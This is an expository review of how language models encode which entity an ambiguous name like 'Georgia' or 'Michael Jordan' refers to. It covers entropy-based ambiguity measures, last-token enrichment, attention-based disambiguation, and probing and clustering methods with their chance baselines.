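# How language models represent which entity a name refers to, and what name ambiguity does to that representation

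## Names, referents and how ambiguity is measured

"Georgia" is the name of a country in the South Caucasus and of a state in the south-eastern United States. Readers usually know which one a sentence is about without noticing the ambiguity. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, receives the same seven letters in both cases and converts them into long lists of numbers. Researchers study whether these numbers differ depending on which Georgia the text is about, and whether that difference becomes harder to find when many entities share the name.

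An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or thing. A mention is one occurrence of a name in a text, and its referent is the entity it refers to. A name's candidate referents are all the entities that people use it for. Names and entities have a many-to-many relationship. The country Georgia is also called "Republic of Georgia" and, in Georgian, "Sakartvelo". Some news reports call the United States "U.S." and others call it "America", while "US" sometimes means the US dollar, as Ilievski, Vossen and Schlobach found in *Systematic Study of Long Tail Phenomena in Entity Linking* (2018).

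This produces two separate problems. One name may belong to several entities (mention ambiguity), so a system can wrongly treat the two Georgias as one place. One entity may also have several names (mention variability), so a system can wrongly treat Georgia and Sakartvelo as two places. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied both problems inside five open models in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, which provides the most direct evidence on the question. They score variability by how much the spellings of an entity's names differ, as with a New Zealand rugby team that appears in their data as both "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori". In the news texts that Ilievski and colleagues examined, variability was much more common than ambiguity. About 26% of entities went by more than one name, while under 7% of names belonged to more than one entity.

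Spelling helps somewhat with variability, since "Emmys" and "Emmy Awards" share most of a word, but it doesn't help with ambiguity. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test built on historical records of the Mongol world, includes five pairs of records in which two different people have the same name. Given only the names, each of five language models scored zero out of five. Five pairs is a very small sample, but this matters little because comparing two identical strings cannot reveal a difference between them. When the models also received evidence from the historical sources, they no longer merged any of these people, and the only decision that wasn't correct was an abstention. Any difference between how a model represents the two Georgias therefore has to come from the surrounding text.

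### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer reads the vector at a token position and adds something to it. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta and one of the five models that Sakata and colleagues studied, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so each token has 33 activations, counting the starting vector as layer 0.

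The layers use a mechanism called attention to add information from other tokens to each token's vector. As a result, "play" has one vector in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play", an example from Schüle (2024), *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. At layer 0, before any attention, the vector depends only on the token, so the vector for "Georgia" is the same for the country and the state. Sakata and colleagues plotted Llama-2 7B's activations for "Georgia" and found the country and the state mixed together at layer 0 and in separate groups at layer 8. The plot covers one name, so it is only an illustration.

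In models of this kind, the activation at a token reflects only that token and the text before it, because attention reaches only backwards. In "Georgia beat Portugal 2–0", for example, the activation at "Georgia" does not reflect the later words that show the sentence is about football. Sakata and colleagues address this by entering each sentence twice and taking the activation from the second copy, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence once. This is sensible, but it means they measure how well a model can separate referents with the full sentence available. In ordinary left-to-right reading, a model has much less context for a name near the start of a sentence.

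### Decodable, used, referring

If the activations at "Georgia" differ between the country and the state, it still takes different evidence to show that the identity of the place is decodable, that the model uses it, and that the model refers to the place.

Identity is decodable if some outside method can recover the referent from the activation. The usual method is a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the information in a form the probe can pick up. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) repeats the standard caution that high probe accuracy does not show that anything later in the model uses that information.

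Two studies show that information can be decodable from a language model's activations without determining its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment restricted to trials on which a model had picked the wrong value from about fifty candidates. A probe on the model's final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder version with category relations. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable with reasonable accuracy, but the directions that the method had found in the activations had only weak control over the model's word predictions. Neither study is about names with several bearers, so it remains open whether the same happens for "Georgia". Testing this requires an intervention, such as copying the activation from a sentence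 about the country into a run on a sentence about the state and checking whether the output changes.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "representation". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI researchers often use it for any internal pattern of activity, while he reserves it for patterns that stand for something in the world. In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for representation, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises: the pattern must carry information about a property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of getting the property wrong. For names, getting it wrong would mean that a mention of Georgia the US state produces an activation like the one for Georgia the country. Harding defines use relative to a particular task, and *Representation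 in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes verdicts about representation less general. The restriction still seems useful for names, since a model could use information about which Georgia is meant when completing "the capital of Georgia is" and ignore it when looking for a rhyme.

Philosophers use "reference" for a relation between words and the world. In 1892, Gottlob Frege distinguished it from sense, the way an expression presents its object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. Mandelkern and Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), argue that a word's referent depends on the history of its use in a speech community, not on the speaker's beliefs or experiences. Rhee, in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), allows language models at most a derivative kind of reference that they inherit from human text.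 Experiments on activations provide evidence about whether an entity's identity is decodable and whether the model uses it, but they cannot settle this dispute.

### Three measures of ambiguity

Researchers need a measure of ambiguity to test whether an entity's identity is harder to read from a model's representation when its name is more ambiguous. Candidate measures come from entity linking, an older task in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia.

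The simplest measure of a name's ambiguity is the number of candidate referents it has. *Evaluating Entity Linking*, by van Erp, Mendes and colleagues, calls this confusability and reports it for seven standard test collections. The average name had between 1.02 and 1.11 referents, although one name in a set of news articles had 29. The paper also estimates dominance, the share of a name's uses that go to a given referent. "Berlin" nearly always means the German capital and seldom Berlin, New Hampshire, so counting two referents overstates how uncertain a reader would be. Average dominance was 0.97 or higher in all seven collections.

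Entropy takes in the whole distribution. If pᵢ is the share of a name's uses that go to candidate i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum running over all candidates. H is zero when every use has the same referent, and for a given number of candidates it is largest when they divide the uses equally. This is the measure Sakata and colleagues chose. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

They published the counts for two names, so we can calculate the entropy H for each. "Ohio" has 198 uses for the state and 12 for the Ohio River, so the shares are 0.943 and 0.057. The state contributes 0.943 × 0.059 = 0.055 and the river 0.057 × 2.862 = 0.164, for a total of about 0.22 nats. Three quarters of the entropy comes from the river, which has 6% of the uses. "Oxford" has 26 uses for the city, 13 for the university, 6 for Oxford, Mississippi, and 6 for the parliamentary constituency. The four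 terms are 0.343, 0.348, 0.252 and 0.252, which sum to about 1.20 nats.

Entropy in nats is hard to interpret. Ecologists had the same problem when they used entropy to describe how many species live in a habitat, and Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that they should always convert it to an effective number of species, e to the power H. Jost and González-Oreja, in *Midiendo la diversidad biológica*, explain this as the number of equally common species that would give the same entropy. By this measure, "Ohio" has 1.2 effective referents and "Oxford" has 3.3. The conversion also corrects a distortion of scale, because entropy rises by the same amount each time the number of equally common referents doubles. Names with two, four and eight such referents have entropies of 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. "Oxford" has more than five times the entropy of "Ohio" but not quite three times as many effective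 referents.

The table sets the two published names beside two invented ones.

| Uses per referent | Candidates | Dominant share | H (nats) | Effective referents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ohio": 198, 12 | 2 | 94% | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| "Oxford": 26, 13, 6, 6 | 4 | 51% | 1.20 | 3.3 |
| Invented: 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 97% | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| Invented: 26, 25 | 2 | 51% | 0.69 | 2.0 |

The name with uses of 97, 1, 1 and 1 has as many candidates as "Oxford" and twice as many as "Ohio", but it is less ambiguous than either, because a reader who always assumed the most common referent would be wrong three times in a hundred. Counting candidates gives a referent with one use the same weight as one with 97. Dominant share ignores how the remaining uses divide, so it does not distinguish "Oxford" from a name with two nearly equal referents.

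Entity linkers are less accurate on names with high entropy, whose uses are spread more evenly among their referents. Ilievski and colleagues tested three linkers and found that accuracy, on a scale of 100, was 20 to 40 points lower for the most even names than for the most lopsided ones. Part of this drop would occur even if a linker ignored context, because always guessing the dominant referent would be right for 94% of the uses of "Ohio" but only 51% of the uses of "Oxford". Their entropy values can't be compared directly with those of Sakata and colleagues, because Ilievski and colleagues divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of times the name occurs. On that scale "Ohio" scores 0.04 and "Oxford" 0.30, and both would score lower in a larger corpus with the same proportions.

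### Bearers that the corpus leaves out

All three measures start from a list of candidates taken from a corpus with labelled mentions. The list is never complete, and van Erp and colleagues point out that the true number of referents for a name is unknown because people name new places, organisations and children every day.

Counting only the entities in a knowledge base can greatly understate how ambiguous a name is. In *Namesakes*, Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) note that Wikipedia alone has more than twenty entities called "Michael Jackson". They built a dataset of 4,148 Wikipedia entities with heavily shared names, then had annotators look at 1,000 mentions of such names in news articles. In 724 of the mentions, the person, place or organisation was not in the dataset, though its name was easy to confuse with one that was. The low figure from Ilievski and colleagues, under 7% of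 names ambiguous, has a similar weakness. They left out mentions whose referent has no entry in the knowledge base, so a John Smith without an entry does not add to the measured ambiguity of "John Smith". They also cite an estimate that about half the people in news articles have no Wikipedia page.

Sakata and colleagues drew their sentences from ZELDA, a labelled collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. Its training portion covers about 822,000 entities, according to *Evaluating Design Decisions for Dual Encoder-based Entity Disambiguation* (2025). Sakata's team dropped every entity with fewer than five uses, because their method needs to average over several activations. They also dropped very long sentences. Their final data contain 7,877 entities, about 1% of the original number. Every candidate in their list for "Oxford" has at least six uses. The five-use minimum would have removed Oxford,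 Ohio, if it occurred only four times in the paragraphs.

Missing candidates usually make a name look less ambiguous than it is. They can also exclude it from the ambiguity analysis, which covers only names with H above zero, because a name that lost all its rarer bearers to the filter counts as unambiguous. Sakata and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their scores, which can reflect a model's confusion of Barack Obama with Michelle Obama only if both are in the data.

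What counts as a separate entity also depends on the labels. ZELDA distinguishes Oxford the city from Oxford the parliamentary constituency, which is correct, but not every reader would draw that distinction. With the text unchanged, merging the two makes the counts 32, 13 and 6, lowers H from 1.20 to 0.89, and reduces the effective number of referents for "Oxford" from 3.3 to 2.4.

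## How a model builds an entity representation from a name

"Michael Jordan" is the name of a basketball player and of a computer scientist who works on machine learning. Language models commonly split the name into two tokens, "Michael" and "Jordan". Many people share each of these names, so neither token identifies a person on its own. A model has to combine the tokens to represent either man, and it also has to use the surrounding text to represent the right one.

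Besides attention, each layer has a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running sum, so the activation x at layer ℓ is

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) comes from attention and m(ℓ) from the MLP. Because attention reaches only backwards, the activation at "Michael" cannot reflect "Jordan", and the last token of the name is the first place where a model can represent the whole name.

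### Facts gather at the last token

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested which activations matter when a model completes a factual sentence. They ran OpenAI's 48-layer GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They first ran the model without noise and saved every activation. Next they added random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved activation at a time, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

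Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the MLPs, since restoring their output at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention. Attention seems to act earlier. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that attention at the last subject token had a strong effect in the earliest layers, probably because the model is joining the tokens of the name there. Attention at that token was not decisive in recalling facts.

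In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what information about an entity accumulates at the last token of its name. They converted that token's activation into a ranked list of words, using the same operation that turns a model's final activation into a prediction of the next word. They measured what share of the top 50 words, leaving out common words, occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For the average of the name's input vectors, it was only about 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, so most of the information is not in the tokens themselves. Zeroing the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention instead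 reduced it by less than 30%.

Geva's team calls this process enrichment. In later layers, attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) read the required fact from the enriched token and carry it to the position where the model predicts the next word. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the word lists are only an approximation, particularly in early layers. They used only prompts that the models completed correctly.

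For "Iron Man", the list from GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", which fit the comic-book hero and not the Black Sabbath song of the same name. One list is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if enrichment adds facts about the dominant referent unless earlier words indicate a different one.

Neither study was about shared names. To change a single fact in a model's weights, Meng and colleagues needed one vector to represent the subject, so they placed the name after 50 short random texts and averaged the resulting vectors. Averaging removes noise when a name refers to only one entity, but for a shared name like "Michael Jordan" it would also remove any information from earlier words that helped tell the two men apart.

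*Patchscopes* (2024) gives an example of a name whose representation becomes more specific from layer to layer. The method inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it in words. Applied to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, it produced a description of Wales the country at layers 1 to 3. At layers 4 and 5, the description was of the title "Princess of Wales", which several women have held. The description fit Diana herself only at layer 6. The order in this single example, chosen as an illustration, suggests that the model first combines the nearest tokens and then adds information from the earlier word that identifies one holder of the title.

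### Turning "Michael" and "Jordan" into one person

Joining tokens is difficult because the facts about Michael Jordan don't follow from facts about people called Michael and people called Jordan. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how a model solves this problem. They gave Pythia 2.8B, an open model, the names of about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, and had it complete a sentence with each athlete's sport.

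The team found that the process divides roughly into three stages. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier name tokens to the position of the last one. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 convert this combination into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Attention heads in later layers, especially one in layer 16, pass the sport on to the prediction. To check this account, the team removed the text before the name, switched off attention from layer 2 onwards, and replaced the later layers with a linear classifier. The simplified model still identified the sport with 85% accuracy using the MLPs up to layer 6, and with up to 94% when they included more layers.

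For two-token names, replacing the first two layers with the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname reduced accuracy modestly. However, a neuron that takes such a sum as input can respond to the wrong combinations of names. Suppose a neuron detects basketball players by taking a weighted total of its inputs and firing when the total exceeds a threshold t. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, their two totals add up to more than 2t. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" together contain the same four parts, so their totals add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must also exceed t. The neuron would then fire for someone who may not play basketball.

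Google DeepMind's team tested two explanations of how the MLPs get around this. The simpler one, single-step detokenization, is that many individual neurons each respond to a first name and surname occurring together, and that each adds all the stored facts about the athlete at once. A neuron might serve several athletes and make mistakes, but the mistakes would cancel out across neurons. Three results contradicted this:

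- The MLP layers should work independently, but cutting the connections between them clearly lowered performance.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and measured how much each neuron contributed to each. The contributions were almost uncorrelated between facts, apart from a moderate correlation between two dates, 1984 and 1992.
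- The neurons that directly affect the answer should detect the combination of names themselves. In the median case, they accounted for only about 23% of the signal specific to the full name, and the rest came from earlier layers.

In the other explanation, hash and lookup, early layers turn the sum into a code, or hash, that makes "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" look unrelated despite the shared token. Later layers match the code to stored facts. In the strict form of this explanation, the coding stage treats every string identically and contains no knowledge of athletes, so a probe for the sport should perform at chance in the early layers and then improve suddenly. Instead, accuracy began at about 50%, against 33% for chance, and rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for the names of real athletes than for made-up combinations,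 which would not happen if the coding stage treated every string identically.

One test did favour the idea. If an MLP preserves the sum, its average output for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should equal its average output for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". On a scale where 0 means the averages match and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary ones, most MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. With randomly shuffled weights they scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training made the layers better at breaking up the sum.

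The team concluded that single-step detokenization and the strict version of hash and lookup are both false. They did not rule out a looser version of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly recode the name but also carry some information about the sport. They describe this version as extremely hard to falsify, so the failure to rule it out is weak support for it. They also say they mostly failed in their larger aim of reverse-engineering the lookup.

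The most important result for shared names is that the sport was nearly as readable when the model received only the athlete's name. A model can evidently look up facts from a name without context. This doesn't show that context has no influence when a name is ambiguous, because every full prompt began with the same example about golf, which gave no clue to the person's identity. The team also kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which favours names that usually refer to the athlete.

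### Regenerating a name from one activation

If the last token comes to represent the whole name, the name should be recoverable from that token's activation. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested this in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They fed the activation at the last token of a name back into the same model in place of an input token, followed by a vector trained to make the model write out the name. They trained one vector for each layer and left the model unchanged. The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of text with labelled names, and the models were from the Pythia and Phi families. The median name was three tokens long.

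The researchers counted a success only when the output matched the original name exactly. In one version of the test the model received nothing but the activation and the learned vector. In the other it also received the original text, so it could copy the name if it found the right place. As a control, they repeated both versions with random three-token strings from the same texts. These are the best results for Phi-2, an open model from Microsoft:

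| | Activation only | With the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Names | about 65% | 93% |
| Random three-token strings | 9% | 19% |

The baseline for the 65% is 33%, the share of names that Phi-2 already regenerated at layer 0, where the last token's vector contains nothing about the tokens before it. The model's layers therefore account for roughly half of the successes. Some of the layer-0 successes are trivial, because about 13% of the names have only one token, and others presumably come from names whose endings give them away.

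Morand and colleagues counted how often names occur in the Pile, the large public text collection used to train the Pythia models. They found that frequency was the main factor, more than length, though frequent names also tend to be shorter. This weakens the comparison with random strings when the model has only the activation. A random three-token string is usually rarer than a name, so the gap between 65% and 9% may partly reflect familiarity rather than anything particular to names. Familiarity is a less likely explanation for the gap between 93% and 19%, because there the model can copy the string instead of remembering it. It more likely has trouble finding where a random string begins.

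Other evidence suggests that models do mark the boundaries of names. In *ToMMeR*, Morand, Tomeh and colleagues (2025) trained a probe with fewer than 300,000 parameters to find the first and last tokens of mentions. Using activations from layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, the probe found 93% of the labelled mentions across 13 test collections. Identifying which Michael Jordan a text refers to requires much more than recognising "Michael Jordan" as a single unit.

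The regeneration test has the same limit, because it checks for a string and not an entity. If an activation for the basketball player and one for the computer scientist both produce "Michael Jordan", both count as successes, whether or not the activations differ. The test can also count an output as an error when the entity is right. Among the published errors, Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which is another name for the same city, and "Major" into "John Major". Other errors preserved the kind of entity, such as "Roberto Mancini" becoming "Carlo Mazzone", another figure in Italian football. These examples suggest that the activations hold information about the entity as well as its spelling, which exact match does not measure.

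In the same study, averaging the activations of all the tokens in a name, instead of using only the last token's, made the name easier to regenerate. But it also made it harder to get from a landmark to its country with a simple linear map, as from the Eiffel Tower to France. The average seems to preserve more of the string but fewer of the facts than the last token does. This supports Sakata and colleagues' choice to report their main results from the last token, although they also ran their analysis on averaged tokens.

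Researchers disagree somewhat about where in the model this happens. When Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski switched off one attention or MLP block at a time, only the first layer had a noticeable effect on the final representation. They concluded that a model builds the representation gradually, with no clear point of completion. Geva's much larger effect came from switching off ten layers of MLPs together. The two results are compatible if neighbouring layers do overlapping work, so that the model can do without any one of them.

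### How attention selects a meaning

Enrichment from the name alone produces the same representation for both Michael Jordans. To tell them apart, the model must use attention to bring in information from earlier words, just as "Atlanta" in "Atlanta, Georgia" shows that "Georgia" means the state.

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that use context to disambiguate words. They studied ordinary English nouns, not names, using 504 pairs of sentences in which one word before the noun settles its meaning, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how closely the two uses of each noun were related. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's two activations for the noun in each pair, then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings these distances explained (R²).

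Larger Pythia models generally did better. R² was 0.15 for the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters, 0.52 for the 410-million model, and 0.60, the best result, for the 6.9-billion model, compared with 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. The researchers then examined the two smaller of these models in detail, using checkpoints saved during training. In the 14-million model, two heads in layer 3 came to direct attention from the noun to the deciding word at about the stage of training when R² rose.

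A head that always attends to the previous word would show the same pattern, since the deciding word comes directly before the noun. Rivière and Trott therefore inserted filler between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, one of the two heads kept attending to "friendly", while the other switched to the filler. Neither head reliably attended to the deciding word when it was a verb or another noun. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that kept attending to the deciding word across all these changes.

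To test whether the heads affect the result, the researchers disabled them by zeroing the weights that determine where they attend, and compared this with disabling other heads in the same layers. In the 14-million-parameter model, disabling the chosen heads reduced R² by 0.03 more than disabling the control heads. As a share of the intact model's R², the extra loss was 21 percentage points. Resetting the weights to their initial values instead raised the extra loss to 0.05, or 33 points. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra loss averaged only about 0.001 across layers, and it disappeared at the layer that best matched the human ratings.

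Context reaches the noun through identifiable heads in a very small model, but in a larger one no single head matters much. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads may duplicate one another's function. They also examined nine further versions of the 14-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

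Names probably depend on similar heads, since attention is the only way earlier words can affect a name's representation, but this study can't confirm that. Interpreting a name may also require knowledge that interpreting "marinated lamb" does not, such as which Michael Jordan would have written a paper on statistics. Rivière and Trott didn't test whether the heads they studied respond specifically to ambiguity, so the same heads might treat the unambiguous "marinated pork" the same way.

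### Names that come before their context

Rivière and Trott excluded the ambiguous verbs in their dataset because the words that settle their meaning come after them, as in "broke the promise". The words that show who a name refers to often come after the name too. In "Michael Jordan scored forty points" and "Michael Jordan proved a theorem", the activations at "Jordan" are identical at every layer, so no probe at that token could distinguish the two people.

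The model can still identify the person later in the sentence, because the positions after "theorem" can draw on both the name and the verb. Morand and colleagues used their learned vectors to examine Phi-2's activations for the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The final-layer activation at "landmark" produced "Eiffel Tower", although the word names no particular building. A method that reads only the last token of a name would miss anything the model computes at later positions.

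Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, proposed the workaround that Sakata and colleagues later used, which is to give the model the text twice and take the activations from the second copy. They tested it on Mistral 7B with sets of three sentences that began identically. One sentence was the reference, another ended with a paraphrase of the reference's ending, and the third ended with a different meaning. With only one copy, the activations for the shared beginning are the same in all three. In the second copy, they were typically closer to the reference's activations when the ending was a paraphrase than when it had a different meaning, which shows that early tokens had picked up information about the words after them.

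The two teams used the method differently. Springer and colleagues told the model to rewrite or repeat the sentence, then averaged the final-layer representations of many tokens. Sakata's team simply repeated the sentence and read a single token, often at a much earlier layer. The test on Mistral shows that later context can reach early words, but it does not measure how much of that context reaches a single name by an early layer.

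A good score on the second copy also does not show that the model separates the country from the state at the first mention of "Georgia". The repetition may make little difference for a name that follows its context, such as "Georgia" in "Atlanta, Georgia".

Language models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it to predict what comes next. In a repeated sentence, the activation at the second "Georgia" may therefore contain a strong prediction of the next word, such as "beat". This could make two activations differ for reasons unrelated to which Georgia is meant. Because different sentences continue differently, this effect alone would tend to scatter mentions of the same place, so it does not obviously explain why activations group by entity. It could contribute to the grouping if sentences about the same place tend to continue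 in similar ways. Comparing the first and second mentions of names that come after the context that disambiguates them would help show how large the effect is, because the model has the information needed to identify the referent at both mentions.

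## How identity is read from activations, and what chance alone would score

Researchers can score how well activations separate Georgia the country from Georgia the state once they have an activation for every mention of "Georgia" and a label for the place it refers to. Sakata and colleagues average the activations of all the mentions of an entity to get its centroid, then assign each mention to the entity with the nearest centroid, using straight-line distance. If the activations separate the two places well, most mentions of the country will be closer to the country's centroid than to the state's.

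### From centroids to a score

The mentions nearest to an entity's centroid form its cluster, and the mentions that really refer to the entity form its class. Purity measures how unmixed the clusters are, and inverse purity measures how much of each class ends up in the right cluster. If C(e) is the cluster of entity e, M(e) is its class and N is the total number of mentions, then

purity = (1/N) Σₑ max_f |C(e) ∩ M(f)|

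inverse purity = (1/N) Σₑ |C(e) ∩ M(e)|

F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

In the first formula, max_f picks the entity with the most mentions in the cluster. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average that stays low if either score is low.

Suppose we have ten mentions of Georgia the country and ten of the state. One mention of the country is closer to the state's centroid than to the country's, and two mentions of the state are closer to the country's centroid than to the state's.

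| | In the country's cluster | In the state's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the country | 9 | 1 |
| Mentions of the state | 2 | 8 |

The country accounts for 9 of the 11 mentions in its cluster and the state for 8 of the 9 in its cluster, so purity is (9 + 8)/20 = 0.85. Inverse purity is also 0.85, because 9 of the country's mentions and 8 of the state's are in the right cluster. F1 is therefore 0.85 too.

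Purity and inverse purity differ when a common entity has more mentions in a rare entity's cluster than the rare entity does. Suppose 30 of the 198 mentions of Ohio the state fall nearest to the Ohio River's centroid, and 4 of the river's 12 mentions fall nearest to the state's. The river's cluster then has 30 mentions of the state and 8 of the river. Those 30 count as correct under purity because the state is the most common entity in that cluster, so purity is (168 + 30)/210 = 0.94. They count as errors under inverse purity because most of the state's mentions are in the other cluster, so inverse purity is (168 + 8)/210 = 0.84.

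Inverse purity is the accuracy of guessing each mention's referent from the nearest centroid. Purity is never lower than this accuracy, so F1 is never lower either.

This method uses the entity labels to compute the centroids, and assigning mentions to the nearest centroid is a form of classification, although Sakata and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised and needing no classifier. It does avoid the choices involved in training a classifier, such as the learning rate. The squared distance from an activation x to a centroid b is ‖x‖² − 2b·x + ‖b‖². The first term is the same for every entity, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest b·x − ‖b‖²/2. This is a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant. A linear probe computes the same kind of sum, but it learns the weights instead of getting them by averaging.

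### Probes and control tasks

Sakata and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the entity from the activation. They used 80% of the mentions for training and 20% for testing, splitting each entity's mentions in about the same proportion. The probe reached an F1 of around 0.9 and did best about a fifth of the way through the models, or layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2 7B.

A test set shows whether a probe works on new mentions, but not what information it relies on. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this in an older language model, ELMo, by also training probes on a task with meaningless labels. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, each word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word.

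The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, since it could learn almost any labelling of the words. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, and that the probe uses this.

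Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, presents them as a baseline for probes, but in their original form they don't suit shared names. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task makes "love" either a noun or a verb, when in real text it can be both. A control task would likewise give every mention of "Georgia" the same label, which a probe could learn from the spelling alone. The real task is harder because it requires two labels for one spelling, so selectivity could be low, or even negative, for a model that separates the country and the state fairly well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two measures of sentence structure that depend more on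 context than on the word itself. This was partly because the probe could so easily identify the word.

A better control for names would shuffle the labels "country" and "state" among the mentions of "Georgia". This preserves the spelling, the number of candidates and how often each occurs, and breaks only the link between each mention and its referent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict which steps in a model's written reasoning have activations that lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier steps succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a step's position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among steps at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

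Control probes, which are trained on shuffled labels, often score well above an even guess. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), they scored about as well as guessing from position alone, with no difference between layers. For "Ohio", the corresponding strategy is to always guess the dominant referent, so a control probe could be right about 94% of the time without any information from the context.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how easily a researcher can misread a high score when there are few possible answers. One task was to name an object's colour, and the data contained about eight colours. In one Llama model, the right colour was among a probe's ten highest-ranked answers 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the control probe. Comparing probes with controls removed false positives for this task in all six models in the study.

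### Why random vectors can score 0.99

Clustering activations by distance can also score well by chance when the vectors are long. Sakata and colleagues gave every mention a vector of random numbers, with no information about the entity or even the name, and ran the same cluster analysis. F1 was 0.01 with 20 numbers per vector and 0.99 with 4,096, the size of an activation in Llama-2 7B. The model's actual activations scored 0.93, lower than the random vectors of the same size.

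Sakata and colleagues attribute this to the curse of dimensionality, a name for the unexpected ways in which data with many dimensions behave. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of methods for measuring the shapes of organisms, notes one of these, that every point is far from every other. A random vector tends to be closest to the right centroid because each mention is included in its own entity's centroid, which moves the centroid slightly towards it. The distance between points doesn't explain this on its own.

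We can calculate the size of this effect for random vectors of d numbers, each with a variance of 1, and n mentions per entity. A mention's squared distance averages d(1 − 1/n) to its own centroid and d(1 + 1/n) to any other, which gives the right centroid an advantage of 2d/n. The squared distances to the other centroids vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2√(d/n), so the advantage is about √(d/n) standard deviations and grows with the number of dimensions.

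The data have about 21 mentions per entity. In 4,096 dimensions the advantage is about 14 standard deviations, so a random vector is almost never closer to any of the 7,876 wrong centroids than to its own. In 20 dimensions the advantage is only about one standard deviation, and there are so many wrong centroids that at least one is nearly always closer by chance. By the same calculation, random vectors should be matched to the right entity about half the time in roughly 300 dimensions, where Sakata and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.48.

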